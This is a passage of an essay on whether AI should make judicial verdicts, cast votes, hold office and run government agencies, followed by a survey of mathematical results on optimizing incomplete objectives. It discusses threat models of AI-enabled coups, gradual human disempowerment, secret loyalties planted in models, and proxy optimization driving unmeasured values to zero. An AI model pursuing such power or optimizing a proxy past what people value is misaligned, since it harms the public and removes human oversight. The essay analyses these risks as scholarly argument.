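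Torrecilla Pinero makes the strongest claim, that moral judgment is inherently personal and so nobody can delegate it. On this account, a society that leaves its verdicts to software has stopped judging. Torrecilla Pinero derives this from five axioms, one of which is that practical wisdom cannot be reduced to anything else. Anyone who believes a machine could judge will reject that axiom, so the derivation is unlikely to change many minds.

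### The case for a well-calibrated machine

The legal scholar Aziz Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, asked whether people should have a general right to a human decision when the state gives them a benefit or uses force against them. European data protection law already contains a version of this right. Huq examined four possible grounds for it:

- People might decide more accurately than machines across the whole population.
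- Individuals have an interest in taking part in the decision and offering their reasons.
- A machine might fail to give reasons or to consider each person individually.
- Machine decisions might harm society more widely, for example by shifting power.

He concluded that none of them justifies a general right.

One of Huq's examples shows how a preference for human decisions can lead to worse results. In 2018, under pressure from residents, Flint, Michigan, stopped using a highly effective machine-learning tool for finding defective water pipes and went back to human choices. It then found defective pipes at a far lower rate. Huq also considers an example that favors human judgment, taken from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil. An automated background check wrongly flagged an Arkansas woman, Catherine Taylor, and she was refused federal housing assistance. The mistake was discovered only because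 "one conscientious human being" looked into it. Her case is a good argument for checking such systems, but a more reliable background check might have prevented the refusal.

Huq disputes that machines are uniquely hard to understand, since people cannot see into each other's minds either, and courts have needed elaborate rules to assess human testimony. He adds that no decision comes purely from a machine, because people choose its design and training data. A right to a human decision must therefore require a person to take part when the system handles the individual case, as well as when people build it.

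Instead of that right, Huq proposes a right to a well-calibrated machine decision. Statisticians call a risk score calibrated if, among people with a score of 20 percent, about 20 in 100 go on to do what the score predicts. Huq's right is broader and includes due process, privacy and equality. Psyche's *What should you do when a machine’s decision does you wrong* explains that it is more a claim to be treated by a sound instrument than to get a correct decision in one's own case.

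The same essay argues that individual appeals to a human can make matters worse. Suppose, purely for illustration, that software grades 1,000 exams and gets 50 wrong, 25 of them too low. Ten of the students whose grades were too low appeal, and examiners correct all ten. A hundred wealthy families also appeal against low grades that were correct, and the examiners give in to thirty of them. The appeals have removed ten errors and added thirty, so 70 grades are now wrong. A review of the software's overall performance would not favor families who know how to complain. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* describes Huq's position as a right to better decisions, whether people or machines make them.

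Solove and Matsumi (2024) dispute the inference that machines should decide because humans are flawed. They argue that automated systems rely too heavily on what can be counted, and that this changes what is being decided. A family court that wants to know whether a mother is a good parent may end up deciding whether she kept her appointments. They also warn that people often review an algorithm's output badly, so adding a human reviewer may not combine the strengths of both. The equal-accuracy test sets these problems aside by assumption, but a government choosing among the systems actually for sale has to consider them.

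Huq is closer to the defenders of human judgment than his conclusion suggests. He would limit machines to decisions that officials make in large numbers and that have enough past data for good predictions, which excludes many matters that now go to trial. He would also keep machines away from "ethical or otherwise morally charged judgments". The remaining dispute is about welfare, hiring, bail and the predictions used in sentencing. Susienka cites Huq as an advocate of the right to a human decision, although Huq's article rejects a general right to one.

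Huq's proposal does not answer Susienka's main point. A calibrated system can treat a large group soundly without anyone having thought about any one member. Whether that is a loss depends on whether people are owed individual attention, and measuring error rates cannot settle that question.

### Inconsistency as an injustice

Critics of human judgment argue that it is unfair even when every judge is honest and careful, because the length of a sentence depends partly on luck. For example, two burglars with the same record commit the same crime, but one gets two years and the other gets four because different judges heard their cases. Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein call this kind of unwanted variation "noise". It violates horizontal equity, the principle that like cases deserve like treatment.

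The argument also reveals a gap in the equal-accuracy test. The best human judges disagree with one another, so no machine can match them all. A machine has to choose one answer, which it can then give to every defendant in the same position.

Tasioulas replies that some of this variation is acceptable. He notes that Kahneman and his colleagues treat bail mainly as a prediction about whether the defendant will flee or reoffend. A judge may also need to consider how serious the charge is and what detention would do to the defendant's children. These values have no common scale, so there may be no best decision, and two judges who weigh them differently can both be right.

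This defends the judges, but the burglar who got four years can accept that both sentences were reasonable and still ask why hers was longer. Tasioulas does not claim to have an answer for every case, and says that balancing consistency and human discretion is difficult and may have no single best solution. Courts can also reduce variation without AI, for instance with sentencing guidelines or panels of judges. Relying on a single system for consistency carries its own risk, because if the system is too harsh with everyone, people have no milder sentences to compare. A harsh judge affects only one courtroom, and people can notice the problem by looking at other judges' sentences.

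### A parking fine, a custody ruling and a murder verdict

These arguments do not all cover the same decisions. The table applies their premises to three cases, though no author discusses all three.

| Position | Parking fine | Custody ruling | Murder verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone must bear the moral weight (Susienka) | Does not apply, since too little is at stake | Requires a person, because close relationships are at stake | Requires a person, because liberty is at stake |
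| Reciprocity among citizens (Tasioulas) | Weak, because the result matters most | Strong, because there may be no single best answer | Stronger for the sentence than for the facts |
| Role-reversibility (Brennan-Marquez and Henderson) | Easy to satisfy, but adds little | Favors a judge who lives under the same family law | Strongest here, because the jury is the model |
| Only descriptive outputs (Robbins) | Requires a person once the driver offers an excuse | Requires a person to decide what is best for the child | Requires a person for everything beyond the physical facts |
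| A well-calibrated machine (Huq) | Permits AI | Probably excludes AI, for lack of an agreed measure of a good upbringing | Excludes AI, because the judgment is morally charged |

A camera can show that a car stayed twenty minutes too long, and few drivers need a person to confirm it. But suppose the driver stopped because her child was choking. Whether that excuse is good enough is an evaluative question, so Robbins's rule would require a person to decide it, even for a small fine. The hearing might cost more than the fine. Role-reversibility also gives an odd result here, because an official is much more likely to get a parking ticket than a judge is to face a murder charge. The person deciding can therefore sympathize most easily when the least is at stake.

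In a custody dispute, one parent may offer a more stable home and the other a closer bond with the child. Tasioulas's argument fits this case well, because courts have no common scale for weighing stability against closeness. But the child has more at stake than either parent. If software could predict violence in the home better than judges can, a rule that kept it out of the courtroom would protect the parents' dignity but put the child at greater risk. A judge could see the prediction and still make the decision, provided the judge did not simply follow it.

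A murder verdict is partly a finding of fact, like a diagnosis. An innocent defendant wants the most accurate verdict available and has the most to lose if AI is excluded. If juries convicted more innocent people than an AI system would, supporters of excluding AI would have to explain to the additional people wrongly convicted why reciprocity justified their convictions. They could answer that a conviction also condemns a person in the name of the community, and that only its members can do this.

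One compromise would let defendants choose an AI judge. Susienka would not stop them, and mentions people who have faced biased treatment in the past. This fits the argument from recognition respect, because a defendant can decline something owed to him. It fits role-reversibility less well, because self-rule belongs to the whole community and one defendant cannot give it up. Another compromise would let an AI system acquit but never convict. Some innocent people whom a jury would have convicted would then go free. But as Susienka notes, judges owe respect to victims as well as defendants, and a dead woman's family might learn from a machine that nobody would be held responsible for her death.

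## Arguments for keeping elections and government in human hands

Elections and governments decide what the law will be for everybody, including people who voted the other way, whereas a verdict applies the law to one person. Proposals to give this work to AI raise three separate questions: whether AI should be allowed to cast people's votes, or make voting unnecessary by predicting them; whether it should be allowed to hold an office, such as a seat in parliament; and whether it should be allowed to do the work of officials, from the tax authority to the police, while people keep the titles. Someone can consistently say yes to one of these and no to another, depending on why they value democracy.

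### What democracy is for

On the instrumental view, democracy is justified by its good results. The philosopher Theodore Lechterman lists the results usually cited in *The Perfect Politician*: democracies tend to do better than other systems at respecting human rights, settling conflicts peacefully, achieving prosperity, moderating inequality and giving people what they want. On the intrinsic view, a society owes its citizens an equal say even if some other arrangement would produce better laws. One recent version of this view, based on social equality, holds that giving some people more political power than others implies that they are wiser or that their interests matter more, and that a society rejects this implication by giving everyone an equal vote.

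The two views have rarely led to different conclusions, because the alternatives to democracy have mostly been rule by other people, often with worse results. Capable AI could change that. For an instrumentalist, the case against AI in government is provisional. Lechterman argues that a consistent instrumentalist would have to accept a moral obligation to hand government over to AI if it governed reliably better than people.

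### Casting and predicting votes

The physicist César Hidalgo has proposed giving each citizen a software agent, trained on what that citizen tells it, to negotiate laws with everyone else's agents. Jamie Susskind, who writes about technology and politics, imagined a "data democracy" in which a central system uses people's travel, purchases, searches and even metabolic rates to work out what they want. Its findings would supplement or replace votes. Both ideas respond to a real weakness of elections. One choice between candidates every few years conveys very little about what a voter wants.

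Suppose a town of 10,000 voters would split 52 to 48, and software predicts each vote with 98 percent accuracy. If its error rate is the same for both candidates' supporters, it will report a lead of about 384 votes instead of 400. The right candidate wins and nobody has to queue. An instrumentalist may see little wrong with this, and may welcome the inclusion of people who were too ill or busy to vote. On the intrinsic view, the town has not held an election, because having a say requires voters to act, and a forecast is only a fact about them that somebody else uses. Voters also lose the power to surprise the government by changing their minds on the way to the polling station.

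Instrumentalists have their own reasons to be wary of counting predicted preferences as votes. Lechterman points out that impulse buying and doom-scrolling may reveal people's vices more than their values, and that some preferences rest on ignorance or hatred, so someone would have to decide whether the system should count them. Using the data to determine a government's mandate would also give people a reason to manipulate it, another instance of Goodhart's law. If purchases counted as votes, a party could subsidize the purchases that favored it, and citizens could buy things just to influence the result.

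Many democratic theorists add that people find out what they want partly by arguing with one another. Data democracy and Hidalgo's proposal both leave this out, although Hidalgo's agents, unlike a forecast, take instructions from a citizen. British voters can already appoint a proxy to vote for them. A supporter of the intrinsic view could accept an agent on similar terms, provided the citizen could check and overrule its vote, but would find it harder to accept one that bargained over a thousand laws the citizen had never heard of.

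### Holding office

So far, AI candidates have been more about publicity than politics. According to Lechterman, a chatbot named Alisa challenged Vladimir Putin for the Russian presidency in 2018, but Kayser-Bril's *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade* found no sign that the man behind Alisa even tried to register the candidacy. Two human candidates who promised to let software guide them did reach the ballot. Andrew Gray won 99 of about 36,000 votes in a constituency in northern England, and Victor Miller won 327 of about 11,500 in the 2024 race for mayor of Cheyenne, Wyoming. In 2023, Romania's government presented an AI adviser called Ion in a live dialogue with the prime minister that later turned out to be staged.

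Lechterman's main objection to chatbot politicians is practical. Besides answering questions and voting on bills, legislators strike compromises with rivals, manage staff, sit on committees and meet people who have problems. He thinks a chatbot could not do all this unsupervised, but he accepts that a more advanced agent might do it better than most humans, so the objection is provisional.

The intrinsic view does not clearly exclude an AI candidate either. If a majority freely elects one, every citizen has had an equal say in the choice. The problem is how voters would control it after the election. They control a politician partly because she wants to win again. A program would seek re-election only if its makers set that as its objective, and it would then be optimizing for votes, which would reward finding out what sways each voter. Experimenters have begun to measure how well AI does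 this, and some laws limit it. The makers could also update the program after polling day, so voters would in effect have elected a company, and only the company could be held accountable to them.

### Running the offices

"Algocracy" means rule by algorithm, and writers use the word in two ways. Lechterman's "algocrat" is a thought experiment about a single system that has read everything ever digitized and governs by its own judgment of justice and the common good. It consults citizens' preferences but isn't bound by them. In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), the Irish philosopher and legal scholar John Danaher uses the word for the more ordinary software that agencies already use to gather data, sort people and recommend or make decisions, leaving less and less for people to do.

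Danaher argues that relying on algorithms could make a government less legitimate even as its outcomes improve. Legitimacy here means a government's right to make decisions that others must obey. He holds that a legitimate procedure needs more than good outcomes, because the people subject to it must also be able to take part in it and understand it. Algorithms may bring better outcomes, so officials will rely on them, but the systems that perform best may be the hardest for people to follow.

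Danaher adapted this argument from the philosopher David Estlund, who asked whether wise people should rule if they really know better. Estlund's reply to them, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?", applies equally well to software.

Danaher also distinguished hidden systems from opaque ones. An agency can publish its methods if people do not know what data it collects or how it uses them, but publication does not help if nobody can follow the reasoning. He considered resisting such systems, having people review them, and improving people's abilities so that they could keep up, but doubted that any of these would be enough.

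His requirement of understanding needs careful wording, because few citizens can follow a central bank's economic models, yet most do not consider the interest rates it sets illegitimate. A more plausible requirement is that somebody outside the agency can work out why it acted and has the standing to challenge it. This requirement would allow some software and rule out some human bureaucracies.

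Lechterman's algocrat, an AI ruler, is a harder case for the intrinsic view than it first seems, because the argument from social equality may not apply to it. Dictators offend against equality because they are people who place themselves above other people. An algocrat would not live among its subjects or collect privileges, and everyone would be equally powerless before it. Lechterman turns to philosophers who value democracy for self-determination. On their account, citizens of a democracy can see the laws as partly their own work, but under an algocrat they would be alienated from a world made for them, however good it was. Lechterman is unsure how much this matters, since many people might give up self-determination for a large reduction in injustice. People in badly governed countries who already have little say in the laws would have less to give up.

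### Is politics a task for machines at all?

The Spanish philosopher Daniel Innerarity (2023), in *The epistemic impossibility of an artificial intelligence take-over of democracy*, argues that algorithms could never govern well. He says some things are beyond AI, "not because it should not do them" but because it cannot. He argues that algorithms need clear categories and a defined problem, but political problems are ambiguous, and much of politics consists of disputing what the problem is. A rise in homelessness may look like a shortage of houses to one party and a failure of mental health care to another. Political decisions are also contingent, meaning that another choice was equally possible and a later government may reverse the one that was made.

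Part of this argument depends on an outdated picture of AI. Innerarity describes systems that follow "if… then" rules, reduce the world to binary categories and ignore context. Language models do not fit this picture, because they handle vague requests and can set out several competing descriptions of the same problem. Innerarity also contrasts a child who can recognize a cat after seeing two pictures with a machine that needs an enormous number. This contrast concerns how some machines learn and does not show what a trained one can do.

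Innerarity's other point is about politics itself, so it does not depend on how computers work. He writes that politics "appears when we know everything that can be known" and the right course is still unclear. Residents who have read every study may still have to choose between a hospital wing and a flood wall, and more data will not settle the choice because they disagree about what matters. Software could easily pick the flood wall, but it would lack the authority to decide for the residents, and Innerarity himself says that a democracy's legitimacy rests finally on popular authorization. His impossibility argument then becomes the intrinsic view. It also leaves room for a great deal of AI in government, because many official decisions, such as which bridge to inspect first, have better and worse answers that can be identified from evidence.

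### The duty to decide well

The case for AI in policy-making starts from what officials owe the public. They exercise power over people who cannot opt out of it, and their mistakes can start wars or leave families poor, so good intentions are not enough. On this argument, a minister who ignores a demonstrably better way of making decisions is at fault, just as a doctor would be if she ignored a more accurate test because she preferred her own intuition. Jason Brennan argues in *Against Democracy* (2016) that incompetent political decisions are presumptively unjust and violate the rights of the people they harm.

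There is good evidence that human policy-makers need help. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected thousands of political forecasts from experts over two decades and found that simple statistical rules usually did better. Other errors come from misreading data. The Gates Foundation began funding the creation of small schools around 2000, partly because many of the most successful schools were small, and eventually spent about $1.7 billion. The statisticians Howard Wainer and Harris Zwerling later used results from Pennsylvania to show that small schools were also common among the worst. Averages vary more in schools with few pupils, so these schools are more likely to rank near the top or bottom by chance. A competent statistician would have caught this error, as would a competent program.

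Supporters of democracy often object that nobody can hold a machine accountable. Supporters of AI reply that a machine is a poor target for punishment, but that if accountability is meant to prevent the next mistake, software may do better than ministers. Engineers can correct every copy at once, they argue, while ministers tend to repeat their predecessors' errors. This reply assumes that someone with the power to order a correction admits that there was a mistake. Governments may be slow to do that, and elections are one way to force them.

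The argument establishes less than Brennan's principle might suggest. Officials need an agreed standard to call one method better than another, and such a standard exists for flood forecasts but not for the choice between a flood wall and a hospital wing. Where a standard exists, a duty to make good decisions requires officials to consult AI and take its advice seriously, but not to give up the decision. An official who consults AI and then explains why she disagreed has met the duty, and neither Estlund nor Danaher gives a reason to forbid that. Excluding AI from policy advice entirely would harm the public through avoidable mistakes.

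### Soldiers, clerks and taxpayers

Another argument for keeping people in government is that governments listen to their people partly because they cannot function without them. They need workers to pay taxes, clerks to process orders and soldiers to enforce them, and any of these people can refuse. When Soviet hardliners tried to seize power in Moscow in August 1991, the KGB's Alpha unit would not storm the Russian parliament building. The coup collapsed within three days. This argument does not depend on claims about dignity or about who decides better.

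*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas, Nora Ammann and colleagues, builds this observation into a general argument. It argues that economies, cultures and states have served people tolerably well both because people steer them deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, and because they depend on human labor and thought. It then supposes that AI becomes a cheaper and better substitute for people in nearly every role. Each company or ministry would have a reason to replace people with AI, because those that did not would fall behind, and no one would have to intend the overall result.

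Suppose a government collects 80 of every 100 dollars of its revenue from wages. A general strike would soon force it to negotiate. If automation cuts the share to 10 dollars and the rest comes from companies run by AI, the government can wait out the strike. Citizens can still vote, but they can no longer put much pressure on the government by refusing to work. Their loss of influence then spreads to other systems, as companies that no longer need workers use their wealth to influence laws and the media, and those laws speed up the replacement of workers. Even if no AI system rebels or deceives anyone, people may eventually be unable to reverse the process, because every way of reversing it depends on the leverage they have lost.

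Oil states are a partial comparison. Political scientists have long argued that rulers who live on oil revenue can ignore their citizens because they do not need their taxes. But Norway was already a stable democracy when it discovered oil, and it has remained one, so strong institutions can evidently survive a change in where the state gets its money. Norway still needs its citizens to staff its ministries and army, however, so its example does not show what happens when a state needs neither their taxes nor their work.

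In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar apply the same reasoning to sudden seizures of power. They argue that people who seized power in the past needed many others to cooperate, and that AI could remove this need. A head of state might replace soldiers and officials with AI systems built to obey one person. A developer might also give a system a secret loyalty that later users could not detect.

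Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, has adopted this "many hands" argument. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes the values Anthropic wants its models to have, notes that illegitimate seizures of power have usually needed many people's help. Anthropic wants Claude's refusal to help to serve as a check, as people's refusal can. The legal essay *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* quotes the passage that compares Claude to a soldier who will not fire on peaceful protesters. Claude is to refuse to help "concentrate power in illegitimate ways", even if Anthropic asks.

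If such training works, AI could staff an office without making it perfectly obedient. But soldiers decide individually, and a coup may fail because a few hundred of them hesitate, while copies of one model are likely to decide alike. The copies may all refuse, which would be a stronger check than any army has provided, or one flaw or secret change in training may make them all comply. A company that trains a model to refuse the company's orders could also train the next model differently. Citizens would have to trust the company or outside inspectors, where they now rely on large numbers of people who do not know each other.

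One reply to the argument from power is that humans have carried out most of the abuses in history. Clerks drew up deportation lists, and soldiers fired when told to. In 1989, the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. He went to prison, and other commanders carried out the order. Refusal can also block a just policy, as when the Kentucky clerk Kim Davis denied marriage licenses to same-sex couples in 2015 after the Supreme Court had ruled in their favor. Human staff therefore don't guarantee just government. But the argument depends only on the weaker claim that a ruler who must persuade many people faces a risk of refusal that a ruler with obedient machines does not. The Moscow coup supports that claim, though Xu's case shows that the risk can be small.

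A second reply is that states that refrain from using AI may lose to states that use it. Kulveit and colleagues treat this competition as one of the forces that drive the process. The pressure is strongest on armies, where a slower or more expensive force may lose a war. Keeping AI out of armies would probably need an agreement between rivals, as with proposals to keep it out of nuclear launch decisions. The pressure is weaker on domestic policing, since relying on human riot police is unlikely to get a country conquered.

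The argument from power would support a different exclusion from the argument for an equal say. It would matter little whether AI drafted laws, but people would still need to drive police vans and approve the seizure of bank accounts, even in routine cases where a machine would do equally well. Taxpayers would pay for staff whose main value was that they might one day refuse an order. The rule could keep soldiers and clerks in their jobs, but if private employers automated, it could not restore the power people had when the government depended on taxing their wages.

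### Albania's virtual minister

Albania has gone further than any other country in claiming to give a government office to AI. Diella began in January 2025 as a chatbot on e-Albania, the government's website for documents and services. On September 11, Prime Minister Edi Rama presented it as a member of his new cabinet. According to IntelliNews' *Albania names world’s first AI-generated minister as Rama unveils fourth-term cabinet* (2025), it was to oversee all public procurement, the contracts through which the state buys goods and works. Rama promised tenders that would be "100% incorruptible".

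Diella did not legally become a minister. DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025) reports that the president's decree on the new cabinet did not list Diella among the ministers. It made Rama responsible for the virtual minister's "establishment and functioning". The legal expert Sokol Hazizaj told DW that an AI minister has no basis in Albania's constitution, which requires cabinet members to be natural persons. When Rama had a video of the avatar played in parliament on September 18, it called itself "constitutional", and opposition members walked out. A month later, DW found no evidence that Diella had any real part in decisions. An IT specialist it interviewed called the system "just a chatbot", and the government had not disclosed its training data, its code or who supervised it.

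Kayser-Bril argued that using AI to choose between bids in public procurement could make corruption easier to hide, although it was reasonable to expect a benefit because software can't take bribes as officials can. Corrupt officials run a risk when they arrange a deal with a bidder. If nobody can audit the system that replaces them, a quiet change to its code or training data could favor the same bidder without leaving a trace or an official who might serve as a witness.

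Prosecutors have since accused senior officials at AKSHI, the state agency that developed Diella, of rigging tenders for a criminal group in return for kickbacks, including cash hidden in wine boxes. According to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026), authorities have ordered the seizure of more than €40 million in assets. The agency's director and deputy director face charges, but by August 2026 no one had been indicted. Diella's own development was not among the suspect tenders. If true, the accusations support Rama's complaint about human officials, but they also suggest that replacing corrupt officials with software does little good if those officials control the software.

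By late 2026, Diella's powers over tenders were still mostly planned. In September, Rama told the UN General Assembly that Albania had created Diella to make services more accessible and the state more accountable, as Zëri's *Rama* (2026) reports. On November 17 he presented a new procurement system. *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, from the government's Media and Information Agency, describes a virtual file for each business that would draw on more than 40 public registers, so bidders would no longer have to collect documents. Diella would also supervise technical specifications, price limits and the evaluation of bids, but Rama said it was still "being prepared" to do this. People would still make the decisions. A second assistant, "Gjoni", is to join Diella, according to 24 Orë's *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual*.

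Albania has therefore tested giving an AI a government title more than letting it decide tenders. There is no record of tenders decided by Diella to compare with those decided by officials, so the case cannot show whether AI would reduce corruption. Rama's own figures suggest a different remedy, which is to negotiate fewer contracts directly, without a public notice. He said that such contracts fell from 31 percent of procedures in 2012 to 2.4 percent in the most recent full year, and most of that period came before Diella existed.

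## Mathematical arguments against optimizing what cannot be fully measured

Albania's planned procurement system is meant to check prices and technical specifications, which a computer can read from a bid. It is harder to record how carefully a builder will mend a road that nobody inspects. Economists and computer scientists have studied mathematically what happens when someone rewards the measurable part of a task and leaves out the rest. Their results do not depend on what friendship or punishment means, so they can apply even where the corruption argument fails, but they require other assumptions that many uses of AI do not meet.

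### Paying for half of a job

In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), the economists Holmstrom and Milgrom use a dispute over teachers' pay as one example. Some reformers wanted to motivate teachers to work harder by tying their pay to students' test scores. Critics preferred a fixed salary because they expected teachers paid by test scores to drill the tested skills and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing.

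In a simple version of the model, a worker divides her time between two tasks, and an hour on either costs her the same effort. Her employer can measure the results of only one task, and pays her a fixed wage plus a bonus that rises with the measured result. The model also assumes that:

- the employer gains nothing if she neglects the unmeasured task completely;
- she will work a certain number of hours without a bonus, and will divide them as the employer asks.

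Under these conditions the best bonus is zero. Without a bonus, she works her usual hours and the employer can choose the most valuable way to split them between the two tasks. With any bonus, however small, an hour on the measured task pays more than an hour on the other and takes no more effort, so she moves all her time to the measured task. The employer gains nothing, even if she also works longer. A penalty for measured results would make her abandon the measured task and work less.

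Suppose a teacher has ten hours a week. She spends t1 hours on tested skills and t2 hours on curiosity, and the benefit to her students is √(t1 × t2). If she spends five hours on each, the benefit is 5. A split of seven and three gives about 4.6, and nine and one gives 3. If the school pays a bonus for test scores and she responds by spending all ten hours on tested skills, the benefit falls to 0.

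The square root makes both tasks essential. If the benefit were t1 plus t2, every split would give 10 and the bonus would do no harm. Whether the argument applies to a domain therefore depends on how its parts combine. A criminal court can count the cases it closes but mostly cannot measure listening to the defendant, and a verdict reached without listening may be worth very little. A parking fine based on a clear photograph loses less value when nobody hears the driver. Friendship is probably more like the trial, since a hundred prompt replies are not worth much if neither friend pays attention to what the other writes.

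Under Holmstrom and Milgrom's more general formula, the case for the bonus is stronger if teaching grammar makes it easier to teach essay writing. They also found that employers should put easily measured tasks in one job and hard-to-measure tasks in another, with strong incentives only in the first. A court could do this by letting software schedule hearings to meet a target while salaried judges hear the cases. This separation would not work for a friendship, because replying to a friend is part of paying attention to her.

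An AI system that only maximizes an objective is like a worker who has no motive except the bonus. The employer in the model can remove the bonus and still get ten useful hours, but a pure optimizer does nothing useful without an objective. The equivalent of paying a fixed wage is therefore to give the task to a person, or to an AI system that isn't a pure optimizer.

### An objective that leaves something out

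*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) presents a model in which people care about several attributes of the world and always want more of each. Resources are limited, so more of one attribute eventually means less of another. The designers give an AI system an objective that includes some of these attributes and omits at least one. The system then changes the world step by step until it scores as highly as it can on that objective.

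Their example is a service that recommends content. Its designers value ad revenue, the quality of users' engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and total value is the sum of the four. The squares of the four amounts cannot add up to more than 100, which represents limited attention. Well-being is very hard to measure and diversity is costly to measure, so the designers include only revenue and engagement in the objective. The table follows one possible path, with an invented starting point and a minimum of zero for each attribute.

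| Stage | Ad revenue | Engagement quality | Diversity | Well-being | Score on the objective | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The score rises throughout, while total value rises at first and then falls below its starting level. A company that tested the system only early on would see both rise and miss the later decline.

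Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell first proved that if the process settles, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. If some well-being remained, the system could give up a little of it, use the freed resources to raise revenue, and score higher, so the process would not have settled. This alone does not show that the outcome is bad, since the gain in revenue might outweigh the loss of well-being.

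Their main theorem gives two conditions under which total value must eventually fall below any given level. First, any large enough change to the world, in any direction, must be either impossible or bad enough to push total value below that level. This tends to hold when each further unit of an attribute adds less value or takes more resources than the last. Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall low enough. If both conditions hold, total value eventually falls below that level whichever attributes the designers include and however the system searches.

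In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Neth argues that the theorem guarantees harm only if an omitted attribute can fall far enough, which it often cannot. In one of Neth's examples, the world starts with two units of happiness and two of beauty. A system that maximizes happiness leaves about 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty, and total value rises slightly. Neth also argues that the first condition is too demanding, because it excludes any scale of value with a limit on how bad things can get, and a proxy can surely cause harm even if there is such a limit.

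Neth proposes a different condition: the world now contains some amount of an omitted attribute, and every possible world with the minimum amount of it is worse than the present one. Maximizing the proxy will then eventually leave people worse off than they are today. To use this result, supporters of an exclusion would have to name something that the domain has now, that the objective omits, and whose complete loss no other gain could make up for. Trust between friends is a good candidate, but it is harder to think of one for a bus timetable. Even where the condition holds, we cannot infer from it how soon the harm will come.

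NeurIPS accepted the original paper, *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), but its summary of the reviews includes a concern about how far the results apply to current real-world settings.

### Remedies and later results

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two remedies, neither of which keeps AI out of any domain. The first is to make the system hold every omitted attribute constant, so that any gain in its score is a real gain. They admit that this is difficult when nobody has a full list of the attributes. The second is for people to revise the objective at regular intervals or switch the system off. In the table, the designers are right to pursue revenue and engagement at the start, because both are scarce, and go wrong only by continuing past the midpoint.

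Regular revision guarantees an improvement only if the system wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough for people to react. Otherwise, the system could destroy a great deal of well-being for a tiny gain in revenue before anyone intervened. People could in theory reach the best possible outcome by combining both remedies, but they would have to know how much each attribute matters at every moment. Neth points out that people use proxies because they cannot measure such things. He suggests a more modest rule: stop when things seem to be getting worse. This requires only a rough sense of whether things are improving and a system that lets people switch it off.

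Including everything people value in an AI's objective does not remove the danger, because the AI may trade those things off at different rates than people do. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) includes the example of a restaurant whose AI manager values both the number of meals served and customers' satisfaction. The manager will waste nothing, so it will end at a point where more of one means less of the other. One such point is serving as many meals as possible to thoroughly dissatisfied customers. The paper proves that for any point of this kind, some objective that rewards both attributes leads there. The worst case is therefore the point that people like least, and it is tolerable if people can live with all of them.

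The proof shows that such objectives exist, but not that training is likely to produce one. The same is true of another result by Cross and colleagues, about systems that agree with people almost everywhere. However little disagreement a test allows, some objective passes it and still gives its highest score to the outcome people consider worst. The researchers describe the objective they constructed for this proof as not particularly natural. *When is unlimited optimization catastrophic*, an informal summary of their work, mentions a stricter test that limits disagreement in every possible situation. That test would exclude the worst cases, but it isn't feasible to carry out.

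*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes how even a small mistake in a system's reward can do damage. In its example, a system should reach a goal but also receives a twentieth of the goal's reward for staying at a step on the way. After reaching the goal, it must spend a very long time in a state that gives little reward, so its average reward is higher if it stays at the intermediate step forever. A dating app could have the same problem if its objective gave a little credit for each reply to a message, because replies are a step toward relationships and couples stop using the app.

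*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proves that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable system with a fixed objective that scores outcomes produces catastrophe unless its designers supply an impractically large amount of information about what they want. Random or simple behavior is safe under the same conditions, because doing great harm takes competence. Progress in AI therefore strengthens the case for excluding a domain because the objective is incomplete, although it weakens the case for excluding one because AI makes mistakes.

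Marklund and colleagues also proved that limiting a system's capabilities by the right amount prevents the catastrophe and produces valuable outcomes. Cross and colleagues likewise recommend limiting optimization, for example with "quantilizers", which choose from among the best-scoring actions instead of always taking the best one. If the top 10 percent of actions are mostly ordinary and good, a system that picks one of them at random will rarely pick an unusual action that exploits a flaw in the objective. These remedies are a stronger argument for limiting how hard AI optimizes than for banning its use.

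A proxy may also remain useful when it is heavily optimized. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) treats the real goal as the proxy plus a gap between them, and examines what happens to the goal as the proxy approaches its maximum. In the strong form of Goodhart's law, the expected value of the goal falls. In other cases, the proxy remains informative and the goal reaches its own maximum. For example, survival after surgery may remain a good guide however hard a hospital pursues it, as long as the hospital cannot turn away its sickest patients. Someone who wants to exclude AI from a domain because proxies fail therefore has to show that optimizing that domain's proxies would harm the real goal.

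### Choices that no single score can rank

The results so far assume that a true ranking of outcomes exists, even if nobody can write it down. The philosopher Ruth Chang denies in *Human in the Loop!* that such a ranking always exists. In her view, two options can be comparable even though neither is better and they are not equally good. She calls such options "on a par" and choices between them "hard choices".

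Kozlovski (2023), in *Should We Leave It to AI to Make Our Hard Choices?*, illustrates the idea with someone choosing between careers in music and accounting. Music offers more artistic pleasure and accounting more security, and neither seems better overall. An extra $500 a year would improve the accounting job but not necessarily make it better than music. If the two careers had been exactly equal, any improvement to one would have put it ahead, so they were not equal.

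If neither a career in music nor one in accounting is better for someone, and an extra $500 would not make accounting better, no single score can represent these judgments. Unequal scores would rank one career above the other. If the scores were equal, the extra $500 would put accounting ahead.

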